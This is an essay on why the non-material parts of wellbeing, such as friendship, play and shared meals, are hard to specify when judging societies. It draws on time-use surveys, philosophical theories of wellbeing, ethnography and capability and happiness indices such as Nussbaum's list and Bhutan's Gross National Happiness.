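# Specifying the non-material parts of human wellbeing when judging future societies

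## What counts as a non-material part of wellbeing, and what would it take to specify it?

In philosophy, wellbeing is whatever is good for a person in itself, not merely as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives pleasure and friendship as examples. People who rank whole societies mostly use other measures, such as income, life expectancy, schooling and infant mortality, as the anthropologists Mathews and Izquierdo point out in *Anthropology, Happiness, and Well-Being*. These measures cover things that matter to nearly everyone, but they don't show whether people have good company, enjoy themselves or have their neighbours' respect. Those things are much harder to state in a form that a stranger could check.

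### One evening on record

A family in Ohio eats dinner together. The older daughter teases her father about his singing, and he teases her back. Afterwards they watch television, and the six-year-old falls asleep against his shoulder.

Suppose the father is one of the roughly 6,100 people interviewed for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), which covers 2025. An interviewer telephones the next day and asks how long each activity in the previous 24 hours lasted, where he was and who was in the room. A coder then assigns each main activity a six-digit code. Dinner is coded as eating and drinking, just as it would be if he had eaten alone. The teasing is not recorded, because it happened during the meal and interviewers collect no information on second activities, apart from the care of children under 13. Watching television counts as leisure, since the Bureau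 doesn't classify an activity as childcare just because a child is present. The sleeping six-year-old may add some minutes of "secondary childcare", meaning time when he had a young child in his care while doing something else, but the Bureau stops counting once the last child under 13 has gone to bed. The Bureau's average for socializing and communicating, 35 minutes a day in 2025, leaves out talk over dinner whenever eating was the main activity.

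National accountants would record even less. *Time-use and economic activity* (2025) criticises the latest international standard for national accounts because it still excludes most of what households produce for themselves, including the cooking. The economist Margaret Reid proposed in 1934 that an activity should count as production if the household could pay a third person to do it. Her test would include the cooking but not the rest of the evening, because he couldn't pay someone to take his place when his daughter teases him.

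De Neve, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing meals with others*, used the survey's question about who was present to show that 26% of American adults ate all of the previous day's meals alone in 2023, a share more than 50% higher than in 2003. Those who ate alone also rated their lives about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 10. A count of shared meals is therefore informative, but it cannot distinguish this dinner from one where the same four people were present and the teasing was meant to hurt.

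### Constituents and causes

The food, the house and the heating are part of the family's *material conditions*, which include income, housing, health care and other things that anyone can count without asking what they mean to people. The teasing and the child's trust are *non-material components* of wellbeing, the parts of a good life that are neither possessions nor bodily conditions. Typical examples are friendship, play, respect and purpose.

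A separate distinction is between the *constituents* of wellbeing, which are part of what it is, and its *causes*, which only help to produce it. Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, compares this to the difference between asking what health is and asking whether smoking is bad for it. Wealth is the standard example of a mere means, as in the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025). Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, adds medicine and sleep.

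Material and non-material things can each be causes of wellbeing or constituents of it. Health is a bodily condition, but it might be a constituent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A good reputation in a village is non-material, but someone may value it only because it gets him credit at the shop. Many things are both causes and constituents, such as friendship, which is good in itself and also means that someone brings food when one is ill.

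Whether something is a constituent of wellbeing or only a cause determines what could replace it. If company at dinner is only a cause, because it lifts people's mood, then a pill that lifted mood equally would do just as well. If company is a constituent, someone who takes the pill and eats alone has lost something, even though they feel fine. We cannot tell from data on happiness which of these is true. De Neve and colleagues leave open whether shared meals make people happier or happy people share more meals, and even an experiment that showed shared meals make people happier would not show that company is a constituent.

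Philosophers therefore use a different test. Hooker imagines two lives as alike as possible, except that one contains more of some candidate good, and asks which is better for the person living it. If the life with more of the good is better, he looks for another explanation. Extra achievement, for example, may have brought extra pleasure, and the pleasure alone may have made the life better. He rejects that explanation for achievement because people often sacrifice pleasure to achieve things, and sometimes never learn that they succeeded. The test requires everything else to be equal, which is easy to stipulate for imaginary lives, but real societies always differ in more than one good.

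### Where the main theories put friendship and play

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of wellbeing into three kinds, and most philosophers still use his division.

*Hedonists* hold that wellbeing consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. For them, friendship and play are valuable only for the enjoyment they bring. A hedonist can still explain why players treat a game as worth playing for its own sake. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people who consciously try to maximise their own pleasure cannot lose themselves in a game, and so get less pleasure from it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they valued, for life, without their knowing that none of it was real. If pleasure is all that counts, the father would miss nothing by having the machine simulate his whole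 evening, including his daughters.

*Desire theorists* hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Friendship then counts for people who want friends, because they want them. This view handles the machine case, since the father wants his actual daughters, not the experience of having them. It has trouble with people who know few alternatives, such as a man raised in a monastery who chooses to stay because he has no idea of life outside. Philosophers call a preference formed by getting used to few options an *adaptive preference*.

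Parfit's example of choosing how to spend an evening shows a less obvious difficulty. He can go to a party with friends or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He stays, and never regrets it. But he might never have regretted going to the party either, so the absence of regret would prove each evening better than the other. Parfit instead compares how strongly he would favour each choice after making it. If he would have been mildly glad he went to the party but is very glad he stayed to read, reading gave him the better evening. This comparison depends partly on a preference he never had, because he didn't go to the party.

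*Objective list theorists* hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, friendship can be part of wellbeing in its own right if it is on the list, but the lists differ. Hooker's contains pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, and he argues against including the appreciation of beauty. Parfit's sample list includes the awareness of beauty and being a good parent, but not friendship, and neither list includes play. Some lists are longer, such as the capability lists used in development work, which set out what people should be able to do and be.

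Clark objects that the threefold division is incomplete. It omits the view that wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, provided the satisfaction does not rest on a basic mistake about that life, such as a wife's false belief that her husband adores her. It also tends to obscure combined theories, on which a good such as friendship benefits people only if they also want or enjoy it. In ordinary cases, much of this matters little in practice, because people want friends and enjoy them, and friendship is on most lists of what is good for people. The theories diverge in unusual circumstances, when the company is simulated or when people are content and have never known anything else.

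### The four parts of a specification

A *specification*, as the word is used here, is a statement of what counts as wellbeing that someone who does not share a way of life could apply to it and get the right answer. Naming a few good things falls well short of that. A full specification has four parts:

- which components count;
- how to recognise each one in an unfamiliar setting;
- how much each one weighs;
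- how they depend on one another.

Hooker and Parfit asked which components of wellbeing count. A complete list matters because a judge will not look for a good that is missing from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that philosophers have only reflective judgement for checking such a list, and that hedonists and desire theorists are in the same position.

Even a shared meal can be hard to recognise in survey data. In 2022 and 2023 the polling company Gallup asked people in 142 countries and territories on how many days in the past week they had eaten lunch or dinner "with someone you know". South Asia had the lowest average, at fewer than four shared meals a week, and respondents in Bangladesh averaged 2.7. De Neve and colleagues warn that respondents in South and East Asia may be less likely to count members of their own household as "someone you know". If so, some of the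 people who appear to eat alone are eating with their families. We don't know how much of the gap this explains.

Abstract goods are even harder to specify. Hooker says that a life contains autonomy when a person has important options and chooses among them by values they have at some point considered. Mathews and Izquierdo describe research among young Indian men for whom happiness includes comfortable guidance from their parents on decisions such as whom to marry. An observer using Hooker's definition might conclude that these men lack autonomy, or that they meet the definition because they have thought about their parents' guidance and value it. To decide, the observer would need to know a good deal about those families.

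The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that any theory could say how much success in one's aims matters compared with personal relations, because the answer depends so much on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when offered a well-paid job far from family and friends. That seems right, but it shows only that people can weigh these things in their own lives. A specification needs weights that a stranger could apply to other people, and the balance varies from person to person. Lindsey (2023), in *Thoughts on flourishing*, observes that some people thrive on absorbing projects with few close ties, while others accomplish little outside the home and live richly through their relationships.

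The last part, dependence, is the easiest to forget. Hooker argues that the elements of wellbeing are separable, so that each adds something whether or not the others are present. If he is right, a judge can assess each element separately and add up the results. If the combined theories are right, most elements count only under some condition, and friendship without enjoyment adds nothing. The father's evening suggests another kind of condition, since teasing is a pleasure between people who trust each other but an insult without that trust. Dependence also works differently for societies than for individuals, because a component can be optional for each person but essential to the society. As Lindsey notes, people can live very good lives without raising children, but a society in which nobody raised children would not last.

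### Three judges

Members of a society don't need a written specification of non-material wellbeing for most purposes. A daughter knows how far she can joke about her father's singing, though she might struggle to state the rule. But members can be wrong about their own lives, like the wife in Clark's example.

An outside observer can learn some of what wellbeing means in a society by asking people to rate their lives, but the ratings can mislead. Mathews (2012), in *Happiness, culture, and context*, accepts the broad survey finding that people in northern Europe rate their lives well above people in the poorest parts of Africa. He distrusts smaller gaps, such as the one between North Americans and East Asians, because Americans are under some pressure to say they are happy, while a few people in Japan have told him that saying so is bad manners. He criticizes researchers who rely on ratings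 alone for looking where it is easiest to look rather than where the answer is likely to be. An observer can instead learn the language, stay for a long time and let people describe their lives in their own words. This observer can still misjudge the society, but a later visitor can go back and check.

Someone judging a society that does not yet exist cannot interview its members or observe their households, and those people have not yet formed any preferences to consult. The judge has only a description, perhaps of incomes, lifespans and technologies. If the description omits friendship or play, the judge has to assume either that they are present or that they are absent.

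### Two mistaken verdicts

Each assumption makes a different error more likely. We may judge that a society lives badly when its members live well (a *mistaken verdict of deprivation*), or that it lives well when an important component of wellbeing is missing (a *mistaken verdict of flourishing*). The obvious remedy for either error tends to make the other more common.

An invented example shows the trade-off between wrongly calling societies deprived and wrongly calling them flourishing. Of 100 societies that are otherwise alike, 50 have real companionship and 50 do not. Among the 50 that have it, an observer finds clear signs in 30, ambiguous signs in 15 and none in 5. Among the 50 that lack it, the observer finds misleadingly clear signs in 4, ambiguous signs in 14 and none in 32. A strict judge, who credits a society with companionship only on clear signs, wrongly calls 20 societies deprived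 and 4 flourishing. If the judge becomes more charitable and accepts ambiguous signs too, the number wrongly called deprived falls to 5, but the number wrongly called flourishing rises to 18.

Changing the rule only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, the judge has to sort the 29 ambiguous societies correctly, which requires a longer visit or a better account of what companionship looks like there. Societies that do not yet exist can't be visited, and nearly all of them are ambiguous, so the verdict depends mostly on whether the judge started out strict or charitable.

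## Why are the everyday parts of a good life hard to write down?

The father in Ohio knows that his evening went well, but he would struggle to tell a stranger how to recognize another like it, for five reasons. He overlooks what he has never lacked, and he has social skills that he cannot explain. The value of what happens at his table also depends on what it means to the family, is shared by four people, and differs from the total value of its parts taken separately. These difficulties need to be considered separately because they have different remedies, and one or two may have none.

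### Nobody mentions what has never been missing

Pierre, the hero of Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, is supposedly the richest man in Russia until the French army takes him prisoner and marches him through the cold with little to eat. William James, in *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings* (1899), quotes the passage in which Pierre first appreciates eating when hungry and talking when he wants to, "because he was deprived of it". He had eaten and talked every day of his life, but if someone had asked him a year earlier what made his life good, he would probably have mentioned neither.

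In *Human Blindness*, a commentary on James's essay, the philosopher John Lachs finds the same thing in less dramatic lives. Small children enjoy simple functions such as chewing or pronouncing words when they first master them. Adults notice these functions again only when they have to relearn them after an illness or accident.

If people mostly mention what they are short of, a list of goods compiled by asking them what matters will tend to leave out what they already have. People in a village that half the young adults have left would talk about company far more than people in a village where everyone stayed, so company would appear on the first village's list and be missing from the second. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins describes a related failure he calls "mismatched saliences", in which someone leaves out something he knows because he doesn't realise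 that the listener needs to hear it.

Pierre is fictional, but his testimony would be open to doubt even if he were real. Bread tastes better to a hungry man, so captivity may have created some of the pleasure he thinks it revealed. People who have lost something and got it back may therefore overstate how much it used to add to their lives. This is more a reason to be careful about how much weight to give food and talk than a reason to leave them off the list. The omission is also fairly easy to fix. Lachs considers ordinary inattention one of the more curable kinds of blindness, because the facts we overlook are in plain view. An interviewer can ask directly about meals and company, or talk to widows and emigrants.

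### Skills that their owners cannot explain

The daughter's sense of how far she can tease her father is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called *tacit* knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without knowing how they do it, or with an entirely wrong idea of how.

Polanyi's explanation depends on the difference between attending to something and relying on it. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscle movements, which she notices only through their result. She can't attend to a movement and rely on it at the same time, and Polanyi argues that if she gave the movements her whole attention, she could no longer ride.

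We read faces in much the same way, relying on the eyes and mouth while attending to the mood or the person. In Polanyi's day the British police reconstructed suspects' faces from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but even the finished picture was only one clue among others. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only in a film of him walking about.

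Polanyi anticipated two objections. The first is that researchers can study skilled people and identify the movements they make. But those people had the skill before anyone identified the movements, and a learner who masters each movement still has to learn how to combine them. The second is that people teach skills successfully, which suggests that they can state what they know. Polanyi answers that teaching works only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to discover what the teacher could not say. Definitions also depend on this effort, because sooner or later the teacher has to point at examples and hope that the pupil understands. A specification could define friendly teasing with a dozen examples, and a reader from another society might still focus on the wrong feature.

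Collins thinks Polanyi made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it is. Some knowledge is tacit only because someone kept it secret or never thought to mention it. Some depends on how our bodies work, like balancing on a bicycle, and science could in principle explain it. Only what Collins calls *collective* tacit knowledge, which people pick up by living in a society, resists explanation "as far as we can foresee". For example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. On this view, the daughter's joke is harder to explain than balancing on a bicycle, because how far she can go depends on what the people around her accept. Collins leaves less unexplainable than Polanyi did, but what remains includes a good deal of company, play and respect.

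A judge doesn't need to have a skill to assess it when success is visible from outside. People who have never ridden a bicycle can see whether a cyclist stays upright. This doesn't hold for friendship, because telling success from failure is itself one of the skills that insiders find hard to put into words.

### The same clearing, seen by two people

While traveling through the mountains of North Carolina, James passed small valleys that settlers had recently cleared. They had cut down the smaller trees and left the charred stumps, killed the larger ones where they stood, and planted corn irregularly among the wood chips. Each settler had built a log cabin plastered with clay and a zigzag fence to keep out the pigs and cattle. He lived there with his wife and children, and they had an axe, a gun, a few utensils and some animals. James found it hideous and thought no modern person should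 be willing to live that way for even a day.

Then James asked the mountaineer driving him what sort of people made these clearings. "All of us," the man replied, and added that "we ain't happy here, unless we are getting one of these coves under cultivation." James realised that he had missed what the clearings meant to the people who made them. He had seen only destruction in the stumps, but the stumps reminded them of hard work that had succeeded, and the cabin meant safety for the family.

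James's inventory of the settlers' possessions was correct, but he was wrong to infer from it how they felt about their lives. A longer inventory would not have helped him, because what the stumps meant to the settlers was not an object he could count.

Play can be even harder to see from outside. James quotes an essay by Robert Louis Stevenson about a game he played as a boy. On dark September nights the boys walked about with lit tin lanterns hidden under their buttoned overcoats. The lanterns smelled, burned their fingers and gave no useful light. The pleasure was in knowing that the lantern was there. An observer would have reported, accurately, that some cold, wet boys were talking nonsense by the sea, but would have missed the game because its rules required the boys to hide it.

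James concludes from such cases that when a participant and a spectator disagree, the one who feels more is closer to the truth. That can't be right in general, because a persecutor may feel more strongly about his cause than any bystander does, and strong feelings can rest on mistakes, as they do for the wife in Clark's example. James himself, at the end of the essay, asks for tolerance only towards people who are "harmlessly interested and happy".

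The story of the clearing is also weaker evidence than it first appears. One man spoke for everybody, and James didn't ask the women in the cabins. The driver's answer showed that at least some settlers took pride in the work, which was enough to refute James's reasoning, but it didn't show how often they were ill, hungry or lonely. James's conclusion that they were deprived may still have been right.

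### Goods that several people share

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in *Irreducibly Social Goods* (1990) that some goods can't be fully described as a sum of benefits to separate people. Antoine Vuille's *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social* (2013) uses the example of four friends who hire a car for a holiday to explain what it means to reduce a social good to individual ones. Saying that the car is good for the group adds nothing to saying that it is good for the four friends.

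Robert Moore (2013), in *Charles Taylor's Langue/Parole and Alasdair MacIntyre's "Networks of Giving and Receiving"*, contrasts friendship with national defence. Defence benefits a whole country, but a household could in theory raise an army to protect only itself, whereas no one could have a friendship alone.

Taylor had two sorts of goods in mind. Some depend on a shared background of meaning. Waving a hand counts as a greeting only where people have that custom, and Neolithic farmers in Syria could not have called a neighbour sophisticated, because their language had no such category. Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*, quotes Taylor's claim that people who value the experiences a culture makes possible must also value the culture for its own sake, because nothing else could produce the same ones. Other goods are good "for us". When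 people dance together or play in an ensemble, part of what matters to each of them is that the others are doing it too.

Vuille objects that none of Taylor's examples meets the strict definition. He argues that something can't be good for a group if it is good for none of the members, and that seems true even of friendship. He proposes the more modest idea that friendship, love, parties and sporting contests have to be good for other people in order to be good for anyone. A guest has fun at a party partly because the others are having fun, and a competitor needs rivals who are trying to win.

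Friendship is hard to capture in records that describe people one at a time. Suppose Ann, Ben, Carl and Dee each name one friend, and each is named once. Ann and Ben might name each other, and so might Carl and Dee, which makes two friendships. Or Ann might name Ben, Ben might name Carl, Carl might name Dee and Dee might name Ann, so that nobody's affection is returned. Each person's record would show one friend named and one mention received in both cases. A researcher who wrote down the pairs would see the difference. Pairs would not be enough to describe a party, however, because how much one guest enjoys it may depend on everyone in the room.

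### Wholes worth more or less than their parts

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes *organic unities*. His main example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody ever sees has little value, perhaps none. Consciousness has little value by itself, since people are also conscious of dull or nasty things. Yet the awareness of beauty, which combines the two, is among the best things there are. Moore thought two bad things could combine in a similar way, so that wickedness together with the pain of a deserved punishment could be less bad than wickedness that went unpunished.

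Moore was asking how good a state of affairs is, not how well a person lives, but his principle is easy to apply to the dinner in Ohio. People enjoy the jokes only if they trust each other, and that trust would add little to the evening if nobody joked or talked. Together, the jokes and the trust may be the best part of the dinner.

This is a problem for the natural way of building a list, examining candidate goods one by one. Hooker compares two lives that differ only in one good, which is more careful than looking at that good in isolation because both lives already contain other goods. But the result may depend on what those other goods are. Extra teasing might improve the life of someone with affectionate relatives and spoil the life of someone whose relatives despise him.

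A judge who knows only that a society contains both teasing and trust doesn't know how valuable they are until she knows whether they occur together. This is true even if adding up the values of individual goods gives the right total. The sum might be right because teasing is more valuable where there is trust, or because the fit between the two is a further good that belongs on the list. Moore rejected the idea that a part's own value changes when it joins a whole, but a judge of societies has little need to settle which explanation is right.

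A more serious objection is that such interactions between goods may be few. Moore's principle implies that adding up the values of separate goods can give the wrong total, but not how often this happens. If Hooker is right that the elements of wellbeing are separable, a list with weights could be quite accurate. Ten goods that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, too many to learn the value of each separately. But if few goods interact, we only need to add a few exceptions to the list, such as that teasing needs trust.

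### What long fieldwork adds to a list

Anthropologists who do ethnography live with a community for months or years and describe its life in detail. In *Values of Happiness* (2016), edited by Kavedžija and Walker, the contributors watched how people went about making their lives better and which values guided them, rather than relying mainly on asking them directly about happiness. The editors accept that this method can't show whether one society is happier than another.

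Harry Walker's chapter on the Urarina of the Peruvian Amazon describes their happiness in its title as "joy within tranquility". A list that scored joy and tranquility separately would miss the meaning of "within", which is that the joy is part of a calm life and doesn't compete with it. Walker's earlier book about the Urarina describes how people there become autonomous through close and unequal relationships in which one person looks after another. An outsider who lists autonomy as a good and dependence as a problem could count the dependence against an Urarina family and miss the autonomy that grows out of it.

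In a study published in the collection *Pursuits of Happiness* (2009), edited by Mathews and Izquierdo, Daniela Heil describes Aboriginal people she worked with in rural New South Wales, for whom being well means being immersed in their kin. A health service that examines one body at a time will miss this. A measure of hours spent with relatives would treat kin as something a person can have more or less of, but in Heil's account, relationships with kin are much closer to being part of who the person is.

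Kavedžija's *The Process of Wellbeing* discusses a harsher case, from Michael Jackson's fieldwork among the Kuranko of Sierra Leone, many of whom live with poverty and the consequences of civil war. The Kuranko have a saying, "The name of the world is not world. Its name is load." As Jackson describes it, living well for them depends mostly on how one bears that load and balances one's own needs against those of other people. They pass this on through stories, whose meaning is often ambiguous. A questionnaire about whether people had achieved their dreams would measure the wrong thing. An outsider might still suspect that this ideal is an adaptive preference, formed because the Kuranko's dreams so rarely came true, and a detailed description of the ideal doesn't rule that out.

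Ethnography has other weaknesses. In *Qualitative Approaches to Culture and Well-Being* (2018), the anthropologist Neil Thin values it for exploring how people are happy, while surveys measure how happy they are. But he points out that it reaches few people, that their stories can be biased, and that anthropologists often have no stated method beyond listening well and writing honestly. Readers therefore struggle to judge how thorough the research was. A good ethnography also falls short of a specification, because someone who has read about the Urarina may recognise joy within tranquillity when visiting them but still not know what to look for in New South Wales.

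### Why anthropologists wrote so little about happiness

Anthropologists mostly avoided writing about happiness, even though fieldwork is well suited to the subject. Kavedžija summarises Thin's 2008 explanation, which names four influences across the social sciences. The first was anti-hedonism, a distrust of pleasure as a serious topic. The second was moral relativism, which made scholars reluctant to judge how well other people live. The third was "clinical pathologism", the attitude that problems deserve study more than the good parts of life do. The fourth was "anti-psychologism", which held back the study of emotions. Some scholars rejected psychologists' assumption that all human minds are basically alike, while others were unwilling to study emotional experience at all.

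Thin wrote in 2018 that even the texts qualitative researchers labelled "wellbeing" had mostly been about its opposite. Kavedžija and Walker add a political reason for this focus: many of their colleagues suspected happiness was a middle-class preoccupation that served a free-market agenda.

Anthropologists did write about the good life. Kavedžija thinks that a concern with what makes life good runs through countless ethnographies, and books on kinship or ritual contain a lot about affection and enjoyment, but the index rarely lists these topics. A people's troubles often get a chapter, while readers have to piece together their pleasures from passing remarks. Someone who judged societies from this literature without allowing for the imbalance would probably conclude too often that they were deprived.

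### An observer with unlimited time

The obstacles described so far could be only practical, since researchers run out of money and the people they study are busy and forget to mention things. We can test this by imagining an observer who never ages or gets bored and can live in any society for as long as she likes. She then has to write a description that someone who has never been there could use.

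Someone who lived in many societies over the centuries would find nearly all the goods that people take for granted, because she would see her neighbours fall ill, move away and lose their friends, and would learn what they missed. She could still overlook something that no one had ever gone without. That omission wouldn't distort her judgments of the societies she had lived in, but it could matter when judging a future society that lost the thing for the first time.

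She would also learn what clearings and lanterns mean to people. James learned what the clearing meant by asking one question, but she might need longer to understand the lanterns, because the boys would have to let her into the game. Lachs argues that a spectator can't cure her blindness by paying closer attention and has to take part, as people do when they go to war or fall in love. With unlimited time, she could take part in nearly everything. She would then have to explain it to readers who hadn't, but Stevenson's account of the lanterns suggests that a good writer can convey a fair amount of the experience.

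Know-how is harder to write down. After enough years in Ohio, she could tell when a joke about someone's singing goes too far, but by then she would be an insider and, like other insiders, would struggle to say how she knows. If Collins is right, she could eventually write down what the body does and what people had neglected to mention. She could not write down the collective part unless somebody produced a scientific explanation of social life, which Collins thinks possible but can't foresee. Her own verdicts would be good, but her instructions to other people would still be incomplete.

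She could record who is friends with whom, who enjoys whose company, and which customs make a gathering possible. She wouldn't need to divide a friendship into two private benefits that each friend could have had alone, which would be impossible however much time she had. Taylor's point, in Vuille's modest version, therefore holds as a limit on the form of a specification, which has to describe relationships as well as people. The sceptic can fairly say that this calls for better records and doesn't make shared goods impossible to describe.

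Time helps least with organic unities. Our observer could live in a thousand societies, judge each one correctly as a whole, and then read a description of a society that combines familiar goods in a way she has never met, such as one with friendship and play but no illness, no ageing and no need for anyone's work. She can use her earlier judgments only if goods affect one another's value in regular ways that she has worked out. Otherwise, she has to judge the new combination afresh, from the description.

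## Can a longer list or a better index close the gap?

Governments and charities have to compare societies now, even if nobody can write a perfect description of a good life. An imperfect list might serve them well if it left out little that mattered and gave each item a sensible weight. Philosophers and economists have produced several serious lists, and the best come much closer to capturing the dinner in Ohio than national income does.

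### A list with play on it

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, names ten "central capabilities" that every society should secure for its members:

- life, of normal length;
- bodily health, including food and shelter;
- bodily integrity, which means moving about freely and safely;
- senses, imagination and thought;
- emotions, such as love, grief and attachment;
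- practical reason, or working out one's own idea of a good life;
- affiliation, which covers living with other people and having their respect;
- a relationship with animals, plants and nature;
- play, including laughter and recreation;
- control over one's surroundings, through politics and property.

This list includes play as a separate item, unlike Hooker's and Parfit's. A judge who took this list to Ohio would at least know to look for affection and laughter.

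Nussbaum doesn't weigh the ten capabilities against each other. Each has a minimum level, and a society that leaves people below any one of them has failed them, however well it does on the rest. Higher wages therefore can't make up for loneliness, and the list can't rank two societies that fall short in different ways. Nussbaum keeps the entries general so that each country can fill in the details, but they don't solve the problem of recognising play or respect in an unfamiliar place.

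The list also covers what people are able to do rather than what they do, since Nussbaum wants governments to leave that choice to them. Someone with every opportunity to play may prefer to work all the time. A society could therefore pass the test if everybody had free evenings but nobody played any more. Nussbaum could reply that people who freely give up play have suffered no injustice. That may be right, but their lives might still be worse than they could be.

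The economist Amartya Sen, who founded the capability approach, has always declined to give such a list. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) argues that different purposes call for different lists, and that people should choose and weigh the items through public discussion. He accepts lists made for a particular purpose, and helped design the UN's Human Development Index, which covers only lifespan, schooling and income, but he objects to a "fixed and final" list. When India became independent in 1947, for example, it made sense to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, and nobody would have listed being able to communicate over the internet.

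Nussbaum thinks this leaves too much open. Some freedoms are trivial and some are harmful, such as the freedom of rich donors to dominate election campaigns, so a theory of justice has to specify which ones matter. For existing societies, the two positions can be combined, because people can start from Nussbaum's list and argue about it. The members of a future society can't join that discussion, so Sen's remedy is unavailable. But his warning about 1947 still applies, and it suggests that any list we write today will miss something they need.

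### How much weight does companionship need?

Sen's further reason for not insisting on a complete list with exact weights is that many comparisons don't need one. Suppose an index scores three societies from 0 to 1 on material conditions and on companionship. Society A scores 0.9 on material conditions and 0.2 on companionship, B scores 0.5 and 0.8, and C scores 0.4 and 0.7. If companionship has weight *w* and material conditions have weight 1 − *w*, A's total is 0.9 − 0.7*w*, B's is 0.5 + 0.3*w*, and C's is 0.4 + 0.3*w*.

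| Weight on companionship | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

B scores higher than A once companionship has a weight above 0.4. An index that omits companionship gives it a weight of zero, which puts A far ahead. Choosing zero is also a value judgement, though the people who built the index may believe they have avoided a controversial one. Few of them would defend that weight if asked.

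B ranks above C at every weight because it is better on both counts. This is the kind of comparison Sen has in mind. A *partial ranking* includes only comparisons that come out the same way under every reasonable set of weights. A ranks above B if everyone agrees that companionship should have a weight between 0.1 and 0.3. But if reasonable people put it anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, we should say that A and B have no ranking.

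Partial rankings are useful for many practical decisions, such as whether to give a village clean water when nobody there will lose anything by it. They help less with the cases people disagree about most, such as comparing a rich, lonely society with a poor, sociable one. They also rank fewer pairs of societies as the list gets longer. If goods were unrelated to each other, one of two societies would be ahead on both of two goods half the time, but ahead on all ten of Nussbaum's only about once in 512 comparisons. Real goods tend to go together, so the true figure is higher, but adding goods to avoid missing something still makes it harder to reach a verdict.

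Even if people agree on the weights, the result depends on how the scores are combined. The totals in the table come from adding, which assumes that material comfort is worth the same with or without company. The Human Development Index has multiplied its components since 2010, so a very low score on any of them sharply lowers the total. If we multiply here, raising each score to the power of its weight, B overtakes A at a weight of about 0.3. At 0.35, A is still ahead if we add, but B is ahead if we multiply. The weights therefore can't be interpreted until someone decides how the goods depend on each other.

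### Asking people for the weights

One way to weight the aspects of wellbeing is to infer the weights from people's choices. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, compiled a list of 136 aspects from major works in philosophy, psychology and economics, and added some of their own. They then asked about 4,600 American adults online to make a series of imaginary choices between two options that differed in only a few aspects over the next four years. One option might bring somewhat better health and the other much more fun. In some choices the respondents decided for themselves, and in others they voted on a national policy. A computer picked the aspects at random, which let the economists estimate how much each one affected people's decisions.

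In the personal choices, the overall wellbeing of oneself and one's family came first, followed by the happiness of one's family, health, being a good person who lives by one's own values, and the quality of family relationships. Life satisfaction, which many researchers treat as the best single measure, came eleventh. Among the 108 aspects the economists ranked, not being lonely came 88th, "the amount of fun and play in your life" 95th, and material standard of living 98th.

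The survey measured how much people wanted a little more of each thing, starting from what they already had, so the low scores for play and company don't show that these hardly matter. Someone with plenty of friends may not care much about making another, and still find life without any friends unbearable. Tolstoy's Pierre would likewise have given food a low score before the French captured him and he went hungry.

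Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and adapt an argument of Sen's to show what such weights can do when circumstances change a great deal. They assume that people prefer a balanced mix of goods to an extreme one. On that assumption, if an index with today's weights falls, the person is definitely worse off, however large the change, but if it rises, the person may be better or worse off. For example, a woman with close friends and a tight budget might care three times as much about a bit more comfort as about a bit more company. If she gained great comfort but lost all her friends, the index might rise even if she were worse off, because it gives her last friend no more weight than her tenth. The index can therefore sometimes show that a very different society would be worse for her, but not that it would be better.

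There are other reasons for caution. The sample was whiter, more educated and more often married than the American population. Social status and power over others received negative weights, but much other research suggests that people value status, so some respondents may have described the people they would like to be. Several aspects overlap, and the top one, overall wellbeing, arguably contains most of the others. Pooling the answers also hid disagreement. A sense of purpose ranked 9th among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among everyone else.

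A larger study by some of the same economists fixes part of this. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked 3,358 people to rate their current level of 126 aspects from 0 to 100, then to choose between changes of a few points from those levels. Aspects concerning family wellbeing, financial stability and health typically weighed 5 to 20 times as much as the average aspect, while life satisfaction weighed only about twice as much. In a later revision of the paper, with 896 respondents, family, money and health still come first.

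The study also found that people within the same demographic group disagreed much more than the groups did with each other, so giving men and women, or young and old, separate weights wouldn't resolve the disagreement. For things that respondents thought were limited more by circumstances than by taste, people who had less tended to want more especially strongly. People in a society where company had become scarce would therefore probably give different weights than Americans do today.

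### Measures that start from local ideas

A list drawn from English-language books may miss what people elsewhere care about. Some countries have instead begun with their own ideas of a good life. The best known is Bhutan, where the idea of Gross National Happiness dates from the 1970s. Its index has nine equally weighted domains: psychological wellbeing, health, education, time use, culture, governance, community vitality, ecology and living standards. Interviewers ask about sleep, trust and help among neighbours, taking part in local festivals, and keeping to Driglam Namzha, the traditional code of dress and conduct.

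Each of the index's 33 indicators has a level that counts as enough, and exceeding it adds nothing to the score. A person counts as happy if they have enough in about two-thirds of the indicators, by weight. In 2010, 40.9% of people reached that mark. The other 59.1% had enough in 56.6% of the indicators on average, so the index was 0.409 + 0.591 × 0.566, or about 0.743. By 2022 it had risen to 0.781.

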